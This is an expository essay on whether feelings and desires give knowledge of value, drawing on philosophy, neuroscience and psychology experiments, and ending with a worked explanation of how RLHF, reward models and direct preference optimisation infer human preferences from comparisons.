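1. For the sharing to be unjust is for it to merit indignation.
2. Indignation involves knowing, or seeming to know, that something is unjust.
3. So indignation involves knowing, or seeming to know, that something merits *indignation*, and to explain that we have to say again what indignation is.

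A defender can reject the second step. On Teroni's account, emotions respond to ordinary properties of things, such as the timing of a joke, and do not represent values. An emotion is fear because of the way it holds a person's attention and prepares them to avoid something, while anger prepares them for hostility. If we can describe indignation like this without mentioning injustice, there is no regress, but that may be difficult. Indignation at an injustice and irritation at a slow pedestrian can both hold a person's attention and prepare them for hostility, and the obvious difference between them is that only indignation is about injustice.

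The second objection is that the analysis leaves no room for direct knowledge of value. Mulligan accepts that people can know that an emotion is justified, but this is intellectual knowledge that something is so. If being unjust is only meriting indignation, it seems nobody could be acquainted with injustice by feeling it.

Mulligan mentions a possible answer in a footnote. Brentano, whom he calls the grandfather of the buck-passing theory, thought that people can experience the correctness of their own love. If Maria can experience her indignation as correct, and being unjust just is meriting indignation, then she is aware of the injustice through her feeling. But people who are wrong also feel that their anger is correct. Maria felt this when she was hungry and angry at the cyclist and the man laughing into his phone. A defender of Brentano's view has to explain how experiencing an emotion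 as correct differs from merely being sure that it is correct.

The two answers are also difficult to combine. The reply to the regress requires an account of indignation that doesn't mention value. If every case of indignation included an experience of its own correctness, merit would be part of what indignation is, and the regress could start again. The defender can avoid this by saying that only some indignation includes such an experience. But then Maria's indignation would not by itself be knowledge of the injustice. Her knowledge would come from her further awareness that the sharing deserved indignation.

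## How well do feelings and desires track value?

When Maria was hungry, she was as sure that the cyclist deserved her anger as she was about the woman with the bread. So we can't tell from her certainty alone whether her indignation is knowledge. We also need to know how often, and under what conditions, feelings like hers are right.

Externalists ask directly whether feelings are reliable, but the question also matters to anyone who thinks a feeling is knowledge only when it is right by more than luck. The answer depends partly on a person's surroundings. Suppose Maria becomes indignant at 90% of the unjust scenes she meets and at 10% of the fair ones. If 50 of the next 100 scenes are unjust, she will be indignant at 45 of those and at 5 fair ones, so her indignation will be right nine times out of ten. If only 10 are unjust, she will be indignant at 9 of those and at 9 fair ones, so it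 will be right half the time.

To work out such figures, someone has to know which scenes are really unjust. We can check fear of dogs against hospital records of bites, but there is no independent record of injustice. Researchers usually have to rely on their own judgement or on what most people say, and both may come from the feelings being tested.

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) suggests a way to study moral learning without first deciding which moral theory is true. On most theories, moral thinking should be impartial, general and consistent, should not depend on anyone's special authority, should guide thought and action, and should take account of harm and benefit. These criteria are useful, but two people could meet all of them and still disagree about whether a child who helped carry the bread should get a larger share of it.

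It is easier to show that feelings are unreliable than that they are reliable. If Maria calls the same way of dividing something unjust on a rainy day and fair on a sunny one, she was wrong at least once, and we can know this without knowing which time. Consistent answers wouldn't show that her feelings are reliable, because she could be wrong every time.

### How feelings learn

The best argument that feelings track value is that experience corrects them. Researchers often describe this with a simple rule, which *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies to monkeys working for large and small rewards:

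new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much one experience changes the expectation.

Suppose you try a new café and expect your enjoyment of the soup to be 2 out of 10. Your learning rate is 0.5. The soup is excellent twice and then disappointing.

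| Visit | Expected enjoyment | Actual enjoyment | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | +8 | 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | +4 | 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | −6 | 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5 |

According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, neurons that release dopamine become more active when a reward is better than predicted, become less active when it is worse, and do not respond when it is fully predicted. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, adds that when rewards are delayed, the signal follows their subjective value rather than their physical size.

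In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) uses this research to defend intuitions, including moral ones. Many psychologists had described them as quick, automatic reactions. Railton replies that the affective system learns flexibly and builds up a picture of what is worth pursuing or avoiding. He gives the example of a fictional defence lawyer who has strong evidence but increasingly feels that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart, and wins. At first she could not have said what was wrong, but her feeling drew on years of experience in court.

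Good evidence supports this kind of learning in simpler cases. Railton reports that foraging animals come close to the best possible strategy, given how far they must travel and how likely they are to find food. People also show prediction errors about money and about whether someone proves trustworthy.

His evidence about infants is weaker. In one type of experiment, infants watch a puppet struggle up a hill while a second puppet helps it and a third pushes it back. Early studies found that most infants preferred the helper. But in 2024 the ManyBabies consortium published a replication with several hundred infants in many laboratories, and only about half of them chose the helper, as we would expect by chance.

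The learning rule is also limited because it brings expectations closer to the *reward*, whatever the reward is. If the café sweetened its soup with lead acetate, you would learn to look forward to the soup. You would correctly predict how much you would enjoy it, but you would be wrong about whether it was good for you.

A similar problem arises for desire. Railton thinks that a desire includes expectations about its object and weakens when experience disappoints them. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) discusses someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because they expect a new and pleasant taste. If the fruit is bland, they will stop wanting it. But they seem to have wanted the fruit only as a means to the pleasant taste, so their disappointment corrects a mistake about the fruit without testing whether pleasant tastes are worth wanting. Maria's desire that the children be treated fairly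 is harder to correct in this way, because it isn't clear what experience would count as finding fairness disappointing.

### What liking and disliking represent

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) thinks that the reward in this kind of learning is a sign of value. He compares two accounts of valence. On the first, which he calls imperativism, a pleasant experience contains a command such as "more of this!" and an unpleasant one contains "less of this!" On the second, which he defends, valence represents *adaptive value*, roughly how much something helps or harms an organism's chances of surviving and passing on its genes. If valence is a command, it is hard to see how it could be knowledge, because commands cannot be true or false.

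His argument has three main steps:

1. Natural selection has made certain things pleasant or unpleasant, such as eating when hungry, tissue damage, and signs that other people admire or hate us. Other things become pleasant or unpleasant when we learn to associate them with these.
2. Valence therefore carries information about adaptive value, much as smoke carries information about fire.
3. Valence guides choice and learning as it does *because* it carries this information. On leading theories of what makes a mental state represent something, that is enough for valence to represent adaptive value.

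An imperativist could accept all this and say that valence is also a command. Carruthers replies that the command would then explain nothing more, since scientists can already describe learning and choice in terms of value. He also points out that valence signals are mainly outside the parts of the brain that plan and start actions, where we would expect commands. And people can't stop looking at a gruesome accident they find horrible, although the command "less of this!" should make them look away. This last argument is the weakest, because curiosity might be stronger than the command.

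If Carruthers is right, liking and disliking can be accurate or inaccurate. In a 1955 experiment, John Garcia and colleagues gave rats sweetened water while exposing them to radiation, which made them ill. The rats then avoided sweetened water. On Carruthers's account, their dislike represented the water as bad for them. This was a mistake, because the radiation had made them ill, but a reasonable one, since rats know nothing about radiation. Beliefs can also affect valence directly. Carruthers cites evidence that wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good.

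Adaptive value is not the same as goodness. A man who spreads his genes by deceiving several families may be doing something with great adaptive value, but it is still wrong. So even if valence tracks adaptive value very well, we need a further argument to show that it tracks injustice or beauty.

### Cards, money and sweat

The Iowa gambling task avoids the problem of finding an independent standard, because the experimenter decides in advance which choices are good. A player draws cards from four decks. In the original version, each card from decks A and B pays $100, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, so the player loses $250 overall. Each card from decks C and D pays $50, and every ten cards bring $250 in losses, so the player gains $250 overall.

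Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1997, with ten healthy people and six patients who had damage to a region at the front of the brain. They measured the players' sweating through the electrical conductivity of their skin and regularly asked them what they thought was going on. *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision* explains that healthy players had stronger skin responses before choosing from a bad deck than from a good one. They also seemed to start avoiding the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients had no such warning responses and, according to *Neural correlates of uncertain decision making*, people with this kind of damage keep choosing the bad decks. Bechara and Damasio concluded that bodily signals linked to emotion can guide people to good choices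 before they consciously know which choices are good.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with healthy people but asked more specific questions. Their players knew enough to choose well much earlier than the original experiment had suggested, and before skin responses had appeared in that experiment. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured skin conductance. The complaint was fair, but later researchers combined detailed questions with skin measurements. They found that most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and they found no warning response that distinguished the decks before then.

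If players sweat before they know a deck is bad, the sweating could be how they first become aware that it is. If they already know, the sweating may be only a reaction to that knowledge, as Mulligan thinks indignation is a reaction to an injustice one has already grasped.

Skin responses do seem to have some connection to good choices. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies and combined the results of 15. They found a correlation of 0.22 between warning responses and performance, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other. They also noted that few of the 20 studies reported following standard procedures.

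Feelings can also mislead players in the game. Decks A and B lose the same amount overall, but A has frequent losses and B has rare, very large ones. Many healthy players keep returning to B, which suggests that they respond more to how often they lose than to how much. Feelings that have nothing to do with the cards can interfere too, as *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports for disgust.

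### People who have trouble identifying their emotions

Money is a very simple kind of value, but to call one thing dangerous and another offensive, a person has to distinguish between ways of being bad. If people use emotions to do this, those who confuse anger with fear should also tend to confuse offence with danger. Díaz and Prinz (2023) tested this in *The role of emotional awareness in evaluative judgment* by studying *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying, describing and thinking about emotions.

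In their first study, 148 participants looked at 12 pictures of things such as a snake, a violent scene, a dirty fridge and a car accident. One group rated how afraid, angry, disgusted and sad each picture made them feel. The other rated how far each picture showed something dangerous, offensive or foul, or an irrevocable loss. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about alexithymia.

Díaz and Prinz calculated how sharply each person distinguished the four values. For each picture, they took the highest rating, subtracted the average of the other three, and divided the result by the average of all four. Someone who rates the snake 80 for danger and 20 for each of the other values scores (80 − 20) / 35, or about 1.7, but would score only about 0.14 if the other ratings were 70.

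In both groups, people with more alexithymia drew less sharp distinctions. A second study with 296 participants covered only values and added a test of attention and three reasoning problems.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between alexithymia and distinguishing values | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Difference between people with high and low alexithymia, in standard deviations | 0.97 | 0.34 |

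In the second study, the link between difficulty identifying feelings and how sharply people distinguished values remained when Díaz and Prinz took attention and reasoning into account, but it was much weaker. People who did better on the reasoning problems also distinguished values more sharply, so emotion does not seem to be the only way to distinguish them. Together, all the measures explained only about 8% of the differences between people. Díaz and Prinz reply that if emotion played no part in distinguishing values, there would be no reason to expect difficulty identifying feelings to have any effect. They also suggest that the effect is small because people with alexithymia can still tell their emotions apart somewhat.

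The link has other possible explanations. People might identify their emotions partly by first judging what kind of bad thing they are facing, in which case the influence would run in the opposite direction. Careless answers could also produce a link, because someone who ticks the middle of every scale will hardly distinguish the values and will get a fairly high alexithymia score. Díaz and Prinz excluded people who failed an attention check, but one check may not catch every careless respondent.

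The study also measures how sharply people distinguish values, not how accurately. A dirty fridge can be both foul and dangerous, so a person who rates it high on both may have understood it better than one who calls it only foul. The results give some support to the idea that emotions help people sort values into kinds, but we can't tell from them how often the sorting is correct.

### Wanting without liking

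Desires might track value less well than pleasures do. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting something and liking it. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without feeding tubes, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers put sugar on their tongues. In later experiments, mice with unusually high levels of dopamine worked harder for sugar but showed no sign of liking it more.

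Several methods have separated wanting from liking in rats and mice, and Carruthers treats this separation as scientific consensus. But a 2016 review by Eva Pool and colleagues found that experiments in humans had given contradictory results, partly because many of them had measured how pleasant people *expected* something to be, which is neither wanting nor liking in Berridge's sense.

If the separation holds in people, it may explain why someone like Amy, the heroin addict, can crave a drug she no longer enjoys and thinks she has little reason to take. Such a craving is a problem for Oddie's view that wanting something is experiencing it as good. He could reply that the drug still *appears* good to Amy. But if her craving is only a strong pull towards it, she is more like Radioman, who turns on radios without seeing anything good in doing so.

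Wanting can also be more accurate than past liking. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a certain lever came with a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated the water and turned away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies urgently need salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before tasting the salt again. Their new desire matched what their bodies needed, which the simple learning rule cannot explain, because all their experience of the salt had been bad.

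People don't always notice what they want. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes children who skip a meal and become grumpy instead of hungry, then are astonished at the first bite by how much they wanted food.

### Does life seem better on a sunny day?

In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people judge their whole lives by how they feel at the moment. Interviewers telephoned 84 people in Illinois on sunny or rainy spring days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were more satisfied on sunny days. But when the interviewer asked about the weather first, the difference largely disappeared, apparently because people then realised why they felt good or bad and stopped treating the feeling as information about their lives.

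This became one of the best-known examples of a feeling that misleads people about value. But the experiment had only about 14 people in each of its six conditions, and later research gives it little support. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared weather records with the answers of more than a million Americans over five years. Most kinds of weather were unrelated to life satisfaction, and the few effects were tiny. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine new studies of mood and life satisfaction with larger samples, and the effects were mostly small and inconsistent.

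So feelings about life as a whole seem less changeable than Schwarz and Clore's experiment suggested. This removes one piece of evidence that feelings are an unreliable guide to value, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. They could be consistently wrong, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast. Moods may also affect other judgements more strongly. Díaz and Prinz mention a large body of research in which people in a good mood judged objects and other people more favourably.

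### Defending a choice one did not make

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*.

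The same researchers and their colleagues later found this effect in people's choices of jam and tea in a supermarket, and in their moral opinions. In the moral study, published in 2012, 160 people rated statements in a paper survey, and the researchers then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two of the statements. About 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many went on to argue for it. In another study, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to prefer that face when they chose again.

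These results cast doubt on the idea that people know why they like something. Gorodeisky and Marcus think pleasure can be knowledge of beauty only if the person is pleased *because* the thing is beautiful. If people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, their stated reasons are poor evidence that their pleasure meets this condition.

The face-swap experiments are less of a problem for the pleasure itself. Failing to notice a swap is partly a failure of memory, and a person may like both faces. A fairer test of whether pleasure tracks beauty would use a pair in which one picture was obviously better. Nobody has shown that a person overwhelmed by a painting would accept a dull one in its place and explain why the dull one was moving.

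### Did evolution aim at value?

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street raised a more general doubt, which would apply even if feelings were perfectly stable. People tend to think that their own survival is valuable, that they should care more for their children than for strangers, and that they should return favours. Evolution explains these attitudes well, since ancestors who had them left more descendants. If we had evolved from animals with a very different way of life, we would probably have different feelings about what matters.

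Street uses this against *realists*, who think that some things are valuable whatever anyone feels about them. Realists have to say whether evolution's influence on our attitudes had anything to do with the truth about value:

- If it had nothing to do with the truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our attitudes were mostly right.
- If evolution favoured ancestors who could *detect* value, realists are making a scientific claim that competes with a simpler one. The simpler claim is that these attitudes made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them to reproduce, whether or not the attitudes were true.

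Street concludes that realism is false and that value depends on our attitudes. On her view, feelings can still be a guide to value, because what is valuable depends partly on them.

In *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism*, Milona (2023) offers realists a reply to the second point. He argues that the two scientific claims don't compete. An animal's eyes both detected predators and made it run, even though seeing predators would have been useless if the animal did nothing about them. Emotions and desires might likewise detect value and move people to act on it. Detecting value would also have been useful if values have effects, as people assume when they say that an unreasonable verdict led to a riot or that bad parenting caused someone's depression.

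Milona supports the idea that values have effects with the example of Felicity, a hiker who finds another hiker badly hurt and wants to help. She would have felt the same if he had severely twisted his ankle or been bitten by a snake, but not if he had only had a slight cut. The serious cases seem to have in common a good reason to help, so Milona suggests that this reason causes her desire.

The reply shows that Street's second option is more plausible than it first appears, but Felicity's case doesn't settle the matter. Every injury that moves her involves a person in obvious trouble nearby, which is just what evolution would have made her respond to. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases where the reason is strong but the person in trouble is far away. Most people feel much less about a thousand strangers with snakebites in another country than about one hiker on the path.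 Oddie would attribute this to the strangers' distance, but without a separate way to measure that distance, his answer is not independent evidence that the feeling tracks value.

### Where feelings have had a chance to learn

Even if evolution gave people poor starting points, experience might improve them. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) accepts Railton's claim that intuitions come from sophisticated learning but says that good intuitions also need good data and good training. Good data covers a range of cases like those the person will face later. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Good training provides feedback that rewards the right things. If a fishing instructor praises trainees for catching the wrong fish, they will become very good at catching those fish.

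The evidence that feelings and desires track value is strongest where both conditions hold. People eat several times a day and soon find out if something makes them ill. They lose money when they choose badly, and they discover whether a friend keeps promises. In such cases they can also check the feeling against something other than itself. The same is true of fear of physical danger, although many people fear snakes more than cars, which kill far more people in most rich countries.

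Feelings about injustice are harder to assess. Greene thinks that moral intuitions work fairly well within a group, where people have to cooperate every day and selfishness soon causes trouble. But when two groups disagree, each may train its members to feel that the other is wrong, and both sets of feelings will seem equally clear to the people who have them. Greene is also wary of intuitions about strange imaginary cases, because people learned them in ordinary life, where pushing someone off a bridge doesn't save anybody. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* goes further and argues that philosophers should not rely on a moral intuition without giving a reason to trust it, however sophisticated the learning behind it.

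Maria has watched people share food since she was a small child, so she has plenty of data, but whether her training was good depends on who raised her. If her family always gave the boys more bread and scolded her for complaining, she might walk past the woman and the children without feeling that anything was wrong.

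## How do machines infer what people value from their comparisons?

Greene's fishing trainees improve because an instructor tells them when they have caught the right fish. Developers who train a program by trial and error also need a measure of how well it is doing. In a video game they can use the score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the measure down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The measure would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how. But most people can tell which of two plates of scrambled egg is better.

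The researchers asked people for comparisons and inferred a measure of what they preferred from the answers. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot, and usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them. With about an hour of human feedback, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a formula that would reward one.

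### Training a language model on comparisons

A *language model* is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A program that predicts web pages well doesn't necessarily give helpful answers, so developers train it further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The team worked at OpenAI and started from its language model GPT-3.

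1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The resulting model produced several answers to each of many new requests, and annotators ranked the answers from best to worst.
3. The researchers fitted a *reward model* to these rankings. This is a program that gives each answer a score, and the researchers adjusted it until its scores predicted the annotators' choices as well as possible.
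4. They trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had at the end of the first step.

Suppose a woman asks how to decline a friend's wedding invitation. Answer A is a short, warm note, and answer B is a long list of excuses. If an annotator picks A, the researchers adjust the reward model so that A's score rises relative to B's. After many thousands of such adjustments, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen. This is the main reason to build one, because the last step needs far more scores than people could supply.

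Ranking several answers at once saves time because a single ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers. An annotator who ranks nine answers provides 36 comparisons.

The method worked well. Annotators preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reward models also predicted individual choices about as well as one could expect, given that two annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of annotators whose rankings were used to fit the models, and about 70% of other annotators' choices.

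### Turning choices into scores

To fit a reward model, researchers need a rule that connects scores with choices. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. As A's lead grows, the probability that an annotator picks A rises towards 100% but never reaches it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

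The formula is simpler when written in terms of odds. The odds that an annotator picks A over B are exp(r(A) − r(B)) to 1. If annotators choose the warm note over the list of excuses 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. So exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 3, and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3 (ln 3), or about 1.10.

The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose annotators also choose the list of excuses over a third answer, a blunt refusal, 75% of the time. The warm note then scores 2.20 points higher than the refusal, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so annotators should choose the note 90% of the time. If they chose it only 80% of the time, no set of three scores would fit all the results exactly.

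Real annotators make many different comparisons, often only one per pair, so researchers can't simply read the gaps off from percentages. Instead they choose the scores that minimise a quantity called the *loss*:

loss = average of −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the option the annotators chose, and especially large when it gave a high probability to the option they rejected. Suppose four annotators compare the note with the list, and three pick the note.

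| Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance of choosing A | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.80 |

A gap of 1.10 gives the lowest loss. At a gap of 3, the reward model's loss is lower on the three annotators who chose A, but so high on the fourth that its average loss is worse than if it had scored the answers equally. If all four had chosen A, a larger gap would always have lowered the loss, so nothing in the choices would have limited the gap.

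### What the scores leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change that difference, because (r(A) + 100) − (r(B) + 100) = r(A) − r(B), so the predicted choices and the loss stay the same too. The note and the list might score 5.0 and 3.9, or −95.0 and −96.1, and no number of comparisons between answers could show which pair is right.

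Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores so that the average was zero, while Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of their contractors' answers to zero. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is bad. Such comparisons can show at most that one thing is *better* than another, not that either is good. An annotator who picks the better of two cruel letters gives the same sort of information as one who picks the better of two kind letters.

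The size of a gap is also ambiguous. To make this visible, we can divide the gap by a number *s* that stands for noise, meaning everything that makes choices vary apart from how good the answers seem:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / s))

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a related method with a noise term like this one but a slightly different curve. The usual formula leaves out *s*, which amounts to setting it to 1.

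Suppose one group of annotators thinks the warm note is far better but reads in a hurry, so the gap is 11 and the noise is 10. A second group thinks the note is only slightly better but reads very carefully, so the gap is 0.11 and the noise is 0.1. In both cases the gap divided by the noise is 1.1, so both groups choose the warm note 75% of the time. A reward model fitted in the usual way would give the same gap for both groups, although the first group's preference is much stronger.

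If the noise were the same for every comparison, it would only change the unit in which we measure preferences. But if people are more careful about medical questions than about jokes, a large gap between the inferred values of two medical answers might reflect only that care.

The gap also depends on what researchers assume about people's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues thought that contractors would sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip was obviously better, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. If contractors choose A 75% of the time, 5 of those percentage points come from random answers, since half of these favour A. The other 70 come from the 90% of cases in which people compare the clips, so they pick A in about 78% of those cases. That gives odds of 3.5 to 1 and a gap of 1.25, whereas the same choices give a gap of 1.10 without the assumption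 of random answers.

### Training towards high scores

Once the reward model is ready, developers adjust the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the answers it produces:

score of the answer − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer)

The second part is the penalty for drifting. It grows when the model becomes much more likely to produce an answer than it was at the start. The number β sets the penalty's strength.

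Without this penalty, the language model might produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers fitted the reward model to comparisons between ordinary answers, so they have little reason to trust its scores for very different ones. The penalty also keeps the language model from repeating the same few high-scoring answers.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this problem. The best possible model takes the original model's odds of giving answer A over answer B and multiplies them by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). Suppose the original model was equally likely to write the warm note and the list of excuses, and the score gap, r(A) − r(B), is 1.10.

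| β | Odds of writing A rather than B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | over 99.99% |

When developers set β to 1, the model writes the note as often as annotators chose it. When they set β to 0.1, the model almost never writes the list, although annotators chose the list a quarter of the time. So how strongly the finished model favours the majority's choice depends on β as well as on the comparisons.

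The result also depends on the original model. If that model wrote the note once for every nine lists, training with β at 0.5 would multiply those odds by 9. The trained model would then write the list as often as the note, even though the list has a lower score.

### Doing without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution also works in reverse. If we know how training has changed the odds between two answers, we can calculate the score gap that would have produced the change:

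r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(new P(A) / original P(A)) − ln(new P(B) / original P(B))]

Here P(A) is the probability that the language model writes answer A. The full formula for a score also includes a term that is very hard to calculate, because it sums over every possible answer to the request. This term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

*Direct preference optimisation* uses this result to skip the reward model. Developers put the expression for the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model itself until the formula predicts the annotators' choices. Suppose β is 0.5, the original model wrote the note and the list equally often, and the model now writes the note 60% of the time. The implied gap is 0.5 × ln(60/40), or about 0.20, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose the note 55% of the time. They actually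 choose it 75% of the time, so training makes the model more likely to write the note. The prediction matches their choices when the model writes the note 90% of the time, as in the table above.

In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat the older procedure at controlling the sentiment of texts, summarising and answering single requests. It is also much simpler to run. But it relies on the same assumption about how scores produce choices, since the scores are still implicit in the language model's probabilities.

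These hidden scores have no fixed zero point, which can be misleading. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) uses the example of deciding whether to keep or replace an engine. Rawat starts with known scores, calculates the best model, and then recovers the scores from that model.

| Engine's mileage | Choice | Original score | Recovered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
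| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered scores keep the original gap between keeping and replacing an engine, which is 1.50 for low mileage and 0.70 for high mileage. But they have shifted down for low mileage and up for high mileage, so keeping a low-mileage engine now scores lower than keeping a high-mileage one, when originally it scored higher. For the same reason, we can't use such scores to decide whether a good answer about a wedding is better than a good answer about tax.

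### Inferring goals from what people do

Researchers can also infer people's goals without asking them to compare anything. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, researchers watch what people do and look for goals that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a measure of success and looks for behaviour that scores well on it.

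To do this, researchers need some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. Imagine a woman who can walk to work by three routes. Over 100 mornings she takes the park 60 times, the main road 30 times and the industrial estate 10 times. If we assumed only that she never takes a worse route when a better one is open, we would have to conclude that all three are equally good, since she sometimes takes each of them. A common assumption is instead that people choose better options *more often*, with

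P(route) = exp(score of that route) / sum of exp(score) over all the routes

With only two routes, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. On this assumption, the park scores ln 2 (about 0.69) more than the main road because she takes it twice as often, and ln 6 (about 1.79) more than the industrial estate because she takes it six times as often.

Rawat traces this family of methods to the economist Daniel McFadden, who used such a formula in 1974 to analyse people's choices. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the same idea to whole sequences of actions. Direct preference optimisation is a later method in this family.

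Even if the route scores are correct, we can't tell from them what the woman wants. The park has trees and is quiet, so she would make the same choices whichever of these she cared about. Rawat reports general results showing that many different sets of scores can explain the same behaviour. Watching people in other settings can help. If she moved to a town where the road with the most trees was also the noisiest, her new route would be evidence of whether she cared more about trees or quiet.

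Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't demonstrate. For example, a person can hardly show a robot with a very different body how to move all its joints. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes both comparisons and inverse reinforcement learning as ways of estimating a person's reward function. But according to Rawat, inverse reinforcement learning is meant to explain what people do, whereas developers who train on comparisons want a score they can use for training. Such a score could make a language model much more helpful without being an accurate account of what anybody values.

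Both methods use people's reactions only as evidence, so the woman's liking for the park doesn't have to be knowledge that the park is good.

### What laboratories do now

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how training has changed since 2022, when human comparisons were central. By 2024, developers who published their methods typically trained models first by imitation, then by direct preference optimisation, and finally on tasks whose answers a program could check. Companies that kept their methods private used many rounds of human feedback. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

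Human comparisons are now one of several sources of scores.

| Source of the score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Annotators pick the better of two answers |
| AI feedback | Another language model picks, often by applying written principles |
| Rubrics | A language model checks an answer against a list of criteria and combines the results |
| Checkable tasks | A program tests whether the answer is correct |

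The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* illustrates when each kind of score is suitable. If a user asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a program can check that the answer is 77 without using anyone's preferences. If the user asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, someone or something has to judge whether the explanation is clear and complete. The lecture adds that developers rarely keep the two kinds of score separate.

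Much of the training in mathematics and programming therefore now uses checkable tasks, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as cheaper and less subjective. For tasks that no program can check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback. Rubrics state what counts as a good answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that they make training depend heavily on the quality of the model that applies them.

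Leading laboratories still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model released in July 2026, states that the company engages workers for "preference selection" and safety testing. But the card describes the aim of the later training as behaviour that matches a constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the values it wants the model to have. It also mentions a review of about one and a half million training episodes from thousands of environments. The card doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from human comparisons.

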